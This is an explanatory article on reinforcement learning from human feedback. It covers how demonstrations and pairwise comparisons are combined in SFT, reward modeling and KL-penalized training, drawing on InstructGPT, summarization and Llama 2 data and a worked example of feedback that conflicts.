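# Using Demonstrations to Start the Policy and Comparisons to Define the Reward

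## Two kinds of human feedback and two ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out behavior, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts toward behavior that scores higher. The rules of a board game supply the reward, but nobody has a formula for scoring how helpful a written reply is or how much passengers like a way of driving, so researchers use data from people. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, such as a played game, a stretch of driving, or a written answer. A comparison is a person's judgment of which of two behaviors is better.

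The system being trained is a policy, meaning a rule or model that chooses actions or writes responses. A language model is a policy that, given a prompt $x$, assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ and samples its reply from that distribution. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good $y$ is as a response to $x$, and training aims to make the policy produce responses with high reward.

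People must be able to do a task to demonstrate it, but to compare attempts they only need to recognize when it has been done well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

One common design, which we call the role split, uses demonstrations to train or guide the policy and only comparisons to define the reward. The main alternative, joint reward learning, fits a single reward to both kinds of data.

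### The three formulas

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce demonstrated responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

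Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}$ is the collection of prompts with their human-written answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that collection. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to what the demonstrators wrote. In robotics and games, the same idea is called behavioral cloning.

This loss is lowest when the model's distribution of answers matches the demonstrators'. If experts open 70% of their replies with a formal greeting, the best-fitting model does too. The loss measures how closely the model matches the demonstrators, not whether an answer is good, so the quality of the model's answers depends on the quality of theirs.

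Comparisons need a bridge from "she picked this one" to a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a rater picks response $y_w$ (the winner) over $y_l$ (the loser). The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, trained to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

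The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the fit to the data, as Liu and colleagues point out. The size of the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much they care, so a trivial improvement that everyone notices gets a large gap.

The last formula brings policy and reward together. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

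$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Prompts come from a distribution $\rho$. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a large value keeps the policy near its reference and a small one lets it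 favor the responses that the reward model scores highest. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and an unconstrained policy tends to find responses that the estimate overrates. The exact solution multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

### Separate roles or one shared reward

The role split consists of the three formulas run in sequence. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues built an early full version for video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Its best-known use in language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI researchers described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors supplied both kinds of data. They wrote answers for a demonstration set of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned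 GPT-3 on those answers. For a separate set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts without human labels, starting from the SFT model and applying a KL penalty for departing from it.

InstructGPT separated demonstrations from comparisons less strictly than the outline suggests. The reward model began as a copy of the SFT model with its last layer removed, so it inherited what the network had learned from the demonstrations. The demonstrations also influenced which pairs the raters saw, because most of the ranked outputs came from SFT policies. (The researchers also shifted the reward so that the demonstrations scored zero on average, but this is harmless for the reason given above.) "Comparisons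 alone define the reward" is therefore accurate only as a statement about the labels used to fit the reward.

Joint reward learning starts from a different reading of what a demonstration is. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who picks better options more often without being perfect. The probability of choosing option $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ is

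$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}} \exp(\kappa\, r(c'))}.$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (Jeon and colleagues write it as $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty.) In a comparison, the option set contains the two behaviors shown, and with $\kappa = 1$ the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. In a demonstration, the set contains everything the person could have done, so the person is in effect choosing the demonstrated behavior over all the others, up to human error.

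Once both kinds of feedback are choices driven by the same reward, combining them is multiplication. Assume that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward is fixed. Then the probability of the whole dataset is

$$P(\text{data} \mid r) = \prod_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{demos}} \frac{\exp(\kappa_D\, r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\kappa_D\, r(x,y'))} \;\times\; \prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\,\in\,\text{comps}} \sigma\big(\kappa_C\,[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big),$$

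and the learner looks for the reward that makes this product large. The coefficients $\kappa_D$ and $\kappa_C$ are the assumed reliability of demonstrators and raters. Where the two sources disagree, the fitted reward is a compromise, and these coefficients, along with the amount of data of each kind, settle who wins.

Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world to show how demonstrations and comparisons complement each other. A robot walks to a goal and may cross a rug on the way. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one over it, and both reach the goal, the comparison rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug to the goal rules out more rewards, because the person could also have taken a path that didn't reach the goal. In their experiments on choosing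 which feedback to ask for, demonstrations were the most informative type early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning it.

That extra information depends on the set of options the demonstrator chose from. Nobody observes what a demonstrator considered, so the learner has to assume this set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse. The set is also enormous. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, name this as a main reason the formalism is hard to use in practice, since the sum in the denominator runs over all possible behaviors. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of the language model Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That allows about $10^{51}$ sequences of ten tokens, so any practical version has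 to approximate the sum.

A formula from Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, puts the two designs on one scale. They choose the reward that maximizes

$$w_1 L_1 + L_2,$$

where $L_2$ measures how well the reward predicts the comparisons, and $L_1$ measures how well the policy that is optimal for that reward predicts the demonstrations. With $w_1 > 0$, both sources pull on the reward. With $w_1 = 0$ the demonstrations drop out of it, and the problem falls apart into the two separate steps of fitting a reward to comparisons and then optimizing a policy against it. Demonstrations can still enter that second step through the starting and reference policy. That is the role split.

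The order of the stages does not show which design a method uses. Brown and colleagues describe training on demonstrations first and then fine-tuning with preferences as the current standard, but they apply this description to two kinds of methods. Some clone the demonstrator's behavior, while others use demonstrations to build a first estimate of the reward, which comparisons then refine. Only the cloning methods could use demonstrations just to start the policy and leave the reward to comparisons, because in the others the demonstrations help define the reward from the beginning.

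### Why demonstrations and comparisons disagree

If people always demonstrated the behavior they would pick in a comparison, the choice of design would mostly depend on cost and data efficiency. The choice matters more when there is a conflict, meaning that people demonstrate one behavior but their comparisons favor another. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this worry about one joint method, warning that training a single reward on an imitation loss and a preference loss at once "may lead to conflicting optimization signals". How a designer should handle a conflict depends on its source.

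Sometimes demonstrators can recognize a good result but lack the skill to produce one. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, used a relatively weak human player as their expert in the racing game Enduro. In such cases the comparisons are the better guide, and a reward learned by treating the demonstrations as near-optimal includes the demonstrators' mistakes.

In other cases the raters misjudge what they see, and then the demonstrations deserve more trust than the comparisons. A rater who could not have written an answer may not notice that it looks right but is wrong. The InstructGPT raters were also not the people who had sent in the prompts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that they could misunderstand what a user intended. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. That limits how well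 any reward model can predict their choices, but it does not show how often they were wrong, since raters can also disagree because their tastes differ.

People can also be competent at a task and judge it accurately, yet want something other than what they do. For example, a person who drives one way may want to be driven another way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks such as lane changes, merges and turns. In a later session, they sat as passengers while an autonomous car performed some of those tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. Participants did not know that their own driving was among the four. To hide this, the researchers changed the scenery and the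 order of the tasks, and smoothed out the jitter of the simulator's steering, which had let some people in a pilot run recognize their own driving. Participants rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored each style for defensiveness, using measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks. Overall, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participant's own (p = 0.012), but the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks when each was tested separately. On one task, several participants had driven more defensively than any of the alternatives, so the average chosen style was more aggressive than the participants' own average.

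Most participants thought they preferred their own driving style. On each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, and the correlation between the defensiveness of their preferred style and that of the style they believed was their own was 0.86. But they were bad at recognizing their own driving. Between 46% and 67% misidentified their style on each task, and the correlation between believed and actual style was only 0.40. If asked whether a car should drive as they do, participants would have confidently said yes, but the resulting car would not have driven the way they preferred. Basu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are not enough here, because people can show how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven.

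A sample of 15 students provides limited evidence. The significance test used roughly 60 data points, one or more per person per task, which overstates the amount of independent evidence. The other two causes of conflict are also hard to exclude. Participants with a year or less of driving experience lacked the skill to handle the simulator properly, and the simulator gave no sensation of motion, which may have led passengers to misjudge speed. Still, a later study, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, similarly reports that the automated driving people chose often differed from their manual driving, with lower speeds, smoother acceleration and larger gaps. By contrast, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, read the earlier literature as converging on the benefits, including comfort,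 of a car that mimics its driver. Part of that disagreement may arise from whether a study measures similarity or asks people about it, since the two gave very different results in the simulator. The safer conclusion is that what competent people want can differ from what they do, without any claim about how often this happens.

### The two-reply example

An invented example illustrates the conflict with numbers. Suppose a language model answers one kind of question and has only two possible replies, a brief one and a full one. Demonstrators write the brief reply 90% of the time and the full reply 10% of the time. Raters comparing the two prefer the full reply 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 1.99$, or about 2. Only the gap matters, so the brief reply can have a reward of 0 and the full reply a reward of 2.

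| Reply | Share of demonstrations | Share of comparisons won | Reward from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 90% | 12% | 0 |
| Full | 10% | 88% | 2 |

The table doesn't show the cause. Demonstrators who know little about the subject might stop after a sentence because they have nothing to add. Raters might be mistaking length for quality. Or the same people might write short replies out of habit but prefer to read longer ones, in which case both columns of percentages accurately record what people do and what they want.

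## The case for giving each kind its own role

In the two-reply example, the model first trains on the demonstrations and learns to write both replies but to favor the brief one. The reward, which comes from the comparisons, then favors the full reply. The demonstrators' 90% never enters the reward, so the designer doesn't have to find out whether they wrote briefly out of ignorance, habit or good judgment. The argument for this arrangement is that demonstrations are better suited to showing how to do a task, and comparisons to showing which result is better.

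### Judging a result without being able to produce it

A policy that only imitates is trained to match the demonstrators' standard of work. A reward learned from comparisons can take the policy past that standard as long as raters can still recognize improvements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) expect reward modeling to scale better than imitation to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time. They also suggest that imitating human driving may be much less safe than optimizing for what people prefer, which fits the simulator study in which participants chose a more defensive style than their own. Liu and colleagues add that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity are hard to capture in a single correct response, so a demonstrator has no obvious answer to write.

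The training loss for imitation is a further problem. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it makes no distinction between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. A short derivation in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) makes the same point precisely. For one demonstrated response $y^*$, SFT adjusts the model in the direction

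$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of steepest increase and $\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}$ equals 1 if the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning uses the same expression with the reward $r(x,y)$ in place of the fraction. SFT therefore acts like reinforcement learning with a very odd reward, which pays only for a word-for-word copy. If the demonstrator wrote the brief reply, the full reply earns zero, even though raters prefer it 88% of the time. That may be an acceptable way to teach a model to write, but it is a poor definition of what to aim for.

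Judging outputs still takes work. Before the labelers in the summarization project compared two summaries, they wrote down what they understood from each one without having seen the original post, because this exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post would miss. Even the researchers often disagreed, choosing the same summary about 80% of the time when one came from the SFT model and the other from a person, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same reinforcement-learned policy. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. As a policy improves and its outputs become more alike, the raters' task gets harder. The argument from people's ability to judge outputs is weak for tasks where they cannot easily evaluate the output at all, which Stiennon and colleagues treat as an open problem.

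### Why comparisons need demonstrations first

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The summarization project collected 64,832 comparisons over thousands of labeler hours. Even at only 2,000 hours, that comes to about 32 bits an hour. (Labelers also marked how confident they were, but the reward model's loss used only which summary won.)

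Mistakes reduce the figure further. On one subset of the data, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. If the researchers' choice counts as correct, and either summary is equally likely to be the better one, a label carries

$$1 + 0.77\log_2 0.77 + 0.23\log_2 0.23 \approx 0.22 \text{ bits}$$

about which summary is better. A written summary is far richer. The human summaries in this dataset ran from 24 to 48 tokens, so at a cautious two bits per token, each one carries between 48 and 96 bits. Most of those bits concern wording, though, and say little about quality. Demonstrations are therefore an efficient way to learn how people write and an inefficient way to learn what makes one text better than another.

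A learner gets even less information from comparisons when its policy behaves at random. A model that gave every token the same probability would produce gibberish, and a rater's choice between two strings of gibberish carries almost no information about good answers. A game-playing agent that presses random buttons has the same problem if it never leaves the first room, since every clip of its play looks equally bad. Jiang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often needs extensive exploration when it has no demonstrations.

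Pretrained language models already write fluently, so they don't start from anything so bad. But they can still fail to produce any response worth preferring. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs in the safety data for Meta's chat models. Raters could pick the less harmful one, but that choice did not show the model what a safe answer looks like, which a demonstration does directly. In one example, an annotator wrote a request for a brutal, profane roast and then a polite refusal that offered constructive feedback instead.

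*Large Language Model Post-Training* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) names these two jobs. "Effective support expansion" enables the model to produce useful behavior reliably, and "policy reshaping" improves behavior the model can already produce. Under the role split, demonstrations do the first job and comparisons do the second. Zhao and colleagues are less strict, since they think SFT can do either.

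A good starting policy also matters because the reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries, according to labelers, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. SFT on demonstrations starts the policy with outputs similar to those that raters have compared, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from them.

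### What it would take to read a reward from demonstrations

Joint reward learning has to assume something about how demonstrators choose, and the two-reply example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose demonstrators pick replies according to their reward with reliability $\kappa_D$, as in the choice formula above. Their 90–10 split then implies

$$\kappa_D\,[\,r(\text{brief}) - r(\text{full})\,] = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2.$$

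The brief reply is better by 2.2 if $\kappa_D = 1$ and by 4.4 if $\kappa_D = 0.5$. The demonstrations determine only the product of $\kappa_D$ and this gap, so the size of the gap depends on the assumed reliability.

Now suppose that demonstrators also have a habit of writing briefly, or find it less effort, and let $b$ stand for the strength of that pull:

$$\kappa_D\,[\,r(\text{brief}) - r(\text{full})\,] + b \approx 2.2.$$

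If $b = 0$ and $\kappa_D = 1$, the brief reply is better by 2.2, as before. If $b = 4.2$, the full reply is better by 2, which matches the comparisons. Both versions predict the 90% perfectly, so more demonstrations of this kind could not distinguish them. The designer's assumption about $b$ therefore determines which reply is better and by how much. Under the role split, nobody has to estimate $b$, because the reward never uses the 90%.

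In a dataset of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the human-written summaries are the highlights that the sites published alongside the articles. Researchers had long treated these highlights as the standard for a good summary, but the labelers hired by Stiennon and colleagues preferred the first three sentences of the article. The greater length of the opening sentences explained only part of this preference. The researchers checked 143 of these judgments, including 20 in which the labeler had strongly favored the opening sentences. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10, they contained information that was not in the article.

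The likely explanation is that editors often wrote the highlights for people who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. The editors were competent but doing a slightly different task, so a reward that treated their highlights as near-perfect summaries would favor omitting whatever a headline usually covers. To correct for this, a designer would need to know how news sites produce highlights, whereas a rater only needs to read the article and the two summaries.

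Comparisons need assumptions about human error too. The Bradley–Terry formula treats raters' mistakes as random noise around a stable preference, so a consistent bias toward long answers would become part of the reward. The reward model can also exaggerate such a bias. In the summarization project, people edited summaries to make them better and shorter. Other human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

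The role split removes the need to model demonstrators, but not raters. Its defenders can reply that raters' errors are easier to manage. The two options are on the screen, so researchers know what the rater was choosing between. They can also give several raters the same pair and see where they differ. In the summarization project, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool for this purpose.

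### From Reddit summaries to Llama 2

Three language-model projects applied the split between 2020 and 2023, and the balance of their data moved sharply toward comparisons.

| Project | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Comparisons per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 123,169 | 64,832 | 0.5 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000 | roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million | 16 to 94 |
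| Llama 2 chat models (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | 51 |

The InstructGPT figures are a range because its rankings varied in length.

Stiennon and colleagues took their demonstrations from Reddit, where people who write long posts often add a short summary. They applied the three steps of the role split to GPT-3-style models and hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries. In about 44% of the comparisons, one of the two summaries was the poster's own, so demonstrations did inform the reward, but only as candidates that a labeler could reject.

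The reinforcement learning step needs no human summaries, so the researchers could use a larger set of about 288,000 posts for it. This set included posts whose summaries they had filtered out of the demonstration data as too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable.

The main test was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the poster's own. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning won about 65% of the time, even after a correction for the length of its summaries. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. Labelers also scored individual summaries out of 7, and gave full marks to 45% of this model's summaries, 23% of the human-written ones and 20% of the SFT model's. Training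 on demonstrations had brought the model roughly to the level of the people who wrote them, and training on comparisons then took it well beyond that level.

However, Reddit users wrote the demonstrations for their own purposes, while trained and supervised labelers produced the comparisons. A fairer test would have fine-tuned a model on careful summaries that took labelers the same number of hours to write. The researchers acknowledge this and say that such a baseline was too expensive. The result is good evidence that careful comparisons improve on casual demonstrations, but some of the improvement may come from the labelers' care rather than from the use of comparisons.

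InstructGPT removes part of that difference, because the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But GPT-3 was trained on neither demonstrations nor comparisons, so these results don't separate the effects of the two. InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against the SFT model is more useful, because the SFT model was trained on demonstrations but not comparisons. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

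Even that figure has more than one possible explanation. Contractors wrote about 89% of the prompts in the demonstration data, while about 80% of the prompts in the comparison data came from OpenAI's customers, as did the test prompts. Some of InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model may therefore reflect comparison data that better matched the test. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, whereas SFT trains it only on human text. After a small mistake, an SFT model may have to continue from text unlike its training data, where it makes further mistakes. Training on its own outputs may reduce this problem regardless of where the reward comes from.

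*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, after one pass through the demonstrations, further training made InstructGPT's SFT model worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen. That is usually the sign to stop, but the researchers trained for 16 passes because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. They then chose the final SFT model by its reward score, so even in the imitation stage they put the quality of the answers ahead of the accuracy of the imitation.

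The Llama 2 researchers put still more weight on comparisons. They started with public instruction data but found that much of it lacked quality and variety, especially for dialogue. Results improved notably when they replaced millions of these examples with a much smaller set from their own annotators. They found that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough and stopped at 27,540. They also examined 180 examples by hand and found the SFT model's answers "often competitive" with those the annotators had written, so they moved annotation effort to comparisons.

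A check of 180 examples, with no win rate, is a rough measure. But the reasoning is sound if the model's answers really were about as good as the annotators', because more writing from the same annotators would have added little. Comparisons can still improve such a model because its answers vary in quality. The researchers sampled up to 100 responses to each prompt and found a gap between the highest and the median reward score, which they interpreted as room for improvement.

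*Llama 2* also argues that annotators vary more in how they write answers than in how they compare them. SFT reproduces that variation, including the careless answers. But if most raters agree that a careless answer is worse, a reward model can learn to score it low, even if the raters who marked it down sometimes write that way themselves. This argument assumes only that people judge more consistently than they write, not that they are better at judging.

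The comparisons arrived in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different versions of the model. The researchers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They collected fresh comparisons before each new round of training, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once the policy produces text unlike the reward model's training data.

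For the first several rounds, the researchers used rejection sampling. The largest model generated several responses to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the response the reward model scored highest. This is close to SFT, except that the model's own best answers replace the human demonstrations. In the last round, they added reinforcement learning of the kind used for InstructGPT after rejection sampling.

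The reward models were much better at judging large differences between responses than small ones. The helpfulness model predicted annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they had marked one response as significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, little better than chance, when they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure. Comparisons can therefore give a strong signal against clearly bad habits learned from demonstrations, but a much weaker signal about subtle ones.

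### An agent in a simulated world

The same order of training works for agents that move and act. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind researchers started with agents trained to imitate people in a simulated 3D world, where one participant gives instructions and another carries them out. People then watched recordings of the agents and marked moments when an agent moved closer to its goal or further from it. The researchers turned these marks into comparisons between moments of the same episode, trained a reward model on them, and used it to improve the agents with reinforcement learning. People who interacted with the improved agents judged them more successful than agents trained only by imitation.

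An agent that moves at random would almost never carry out a spoken instruction, so a viewer would have little progress to mark. A programmer would struggle to write a formula for whether an agent is "tidying up", but a viewer can see whether it is making progress.

### The order of training in current recipes

Developers still generally begin with SFT, but they now follow it with more stages. Jiang and colleagues report that SFT and reinforcement learning usually run one after the other, and that studies from 2023 to 2025 increasingly use both. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar move from simple instruction tuning to long sequences of stages. After training on outside examples, a developer may apply preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs, and then transfer what one model has learned to another. Preference optimization includes direct preference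 optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

The last of these stages returns to imitation, but with demonstrations from a model. Llama 2 already included a version of this, in which the smaller models learned from the largest model's best responses. Those responses were selected using a reward based on comparisons, so they raise fewer concerns about human error than the initial demonstrations.

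For mathematics and programming, the reward in reinforcement learning now often comes from a program that checks the answer or runs tests, so people's comparisons are no longer its only source. SFT still provides the starting policy in such a pipeline, because a checker gives no useful signal if the model never solves the problem.

Some newer methods mix the stages more closely. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues describe one that switches back to SFT whenever the policy performs badly, and others that give the policy the opening of an expert's solution and let it finish. These methods stay within the role split because they use demonstrations to help the policy find good behavior without changing the reward. But the survey also includes a method that breaks an expert's reasoning into steps and rewards the policy for matching them, which makes demonstrations part of the reward. Current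 practice supports the order of the stages more strongly than it supports keeping demonstrations out of the reward.

### What the case assumes

Splitting the roles keeps the demonstrators' mistakes out of the reward, but the policy still learns them at the start, so the case for separate roles assumes that later training can correct them. In the two-reply example, the SFT model writes the brief reply nine times out of ten, and the design succeeds only if the next stage moves it to the full one. The win rates for Reddit summaries and InstructGPT show that later training can improve a model on average, but not that it removes every habit the demonstrations taught. The reward model can learn little about a habit that rarely appears in a comparison, or that makes only a subtle difference when it does.

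## The case that the conflict returns through the starting policy

Reinforcement learning will replace the brief reply with the full one only as far as its objective favors the change. The KL penalty in that objective favors staying near the SFT model, which gives brief replies. On a less favorable view of the role split, the conflict therefore remains in the policy even though the design keeps it out of the reward.

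### The best policy under the KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, with the SFT model as the reference policy, the KL-penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The policy with the highest value of $J$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

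Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve this formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \beta\log Z$, and put the result into $J$. The SFT probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains this derivation, and Fan (2026) uses calculus to derive the same formula in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

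Training that improves $J$ brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$, and the SFT probabilities are a factor in $\pi^*$. Better optimization therefore cannot remove the demonstrators' influence. (Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum, as Fan notes, so the formula describes where training is heading and not where any particular model ends up.)

Taking logarithms shows how the two kinds of feedback combine:

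$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y) - \log Z(x).$$

This pools two opinions, giving the demonstrators' log-probabilities weight 1 and the comparison reward weight $1/\beta$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes training as preserving the base policy while "exponentially tilting it by the reward".

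The objective itself can also be rewritten. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into an entropy term $H(\pi)$, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly, and the average log-probability under the reference policy. With that split,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\,r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\big] + \beta H(\pi).$$

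The expression in square brackets acts as the policy's real reward. Comparisons alone define $r$, but the expression adds a bonus for responses that the demonstrators would probably have written.

Defenders of the role split can answer that $r$ still exists separately. A designer can use it to score responses without the bonus, change $\beta$ and train again, or train a different model on it. All of this is harder with a jointly learned reward, which already mixes demonstrations and comparisons. But a separate $r$ helps only a designer who notices the conflict, and users interact with the policy, not with $r$.

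### How β settles the two-reply conflict

In the two-reply example, the SFT model is nine times as likely to produce the brief reply as the full one. The reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the full reply by $e^{2/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Weight on the reward ($1/\beta$) | Factor applied to the full reply's odds | Full reply's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
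| 0.91 | 1.1 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 55 | 86% |

The two replies tie at $\beta = 2/\ln 9 \approx 0.91$. Above that value, the best policy mostly writes the brief reply, which raters reject 88% of the time, even though the reward model is perfectly accurate and the optimization is exact. At $\beta = 1$, the brief reply scores $0 + \ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ in the square brackets and the full reply scores $2 + \ln 0.1 \approx -0.30$, so the bonus reverses the raters' ranking.

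The usual test of success could easily miss this. Suppose raters compare the policy at $\beta = 1$ with the SFT model, and choose at random when both give the same reply. The trained policy wins about 63% of the time, because it writes the full reply 45% of the time and the SFT model only 10%. A researcher would report a clear improvement, even though the policy still writes the less popular reply more than half the time. A policy that always wrote the full reply would win 84% of the time. Win rates such as those for InstructGPT are therefore compatible with a policy that keeps much of the SFT model's habits.

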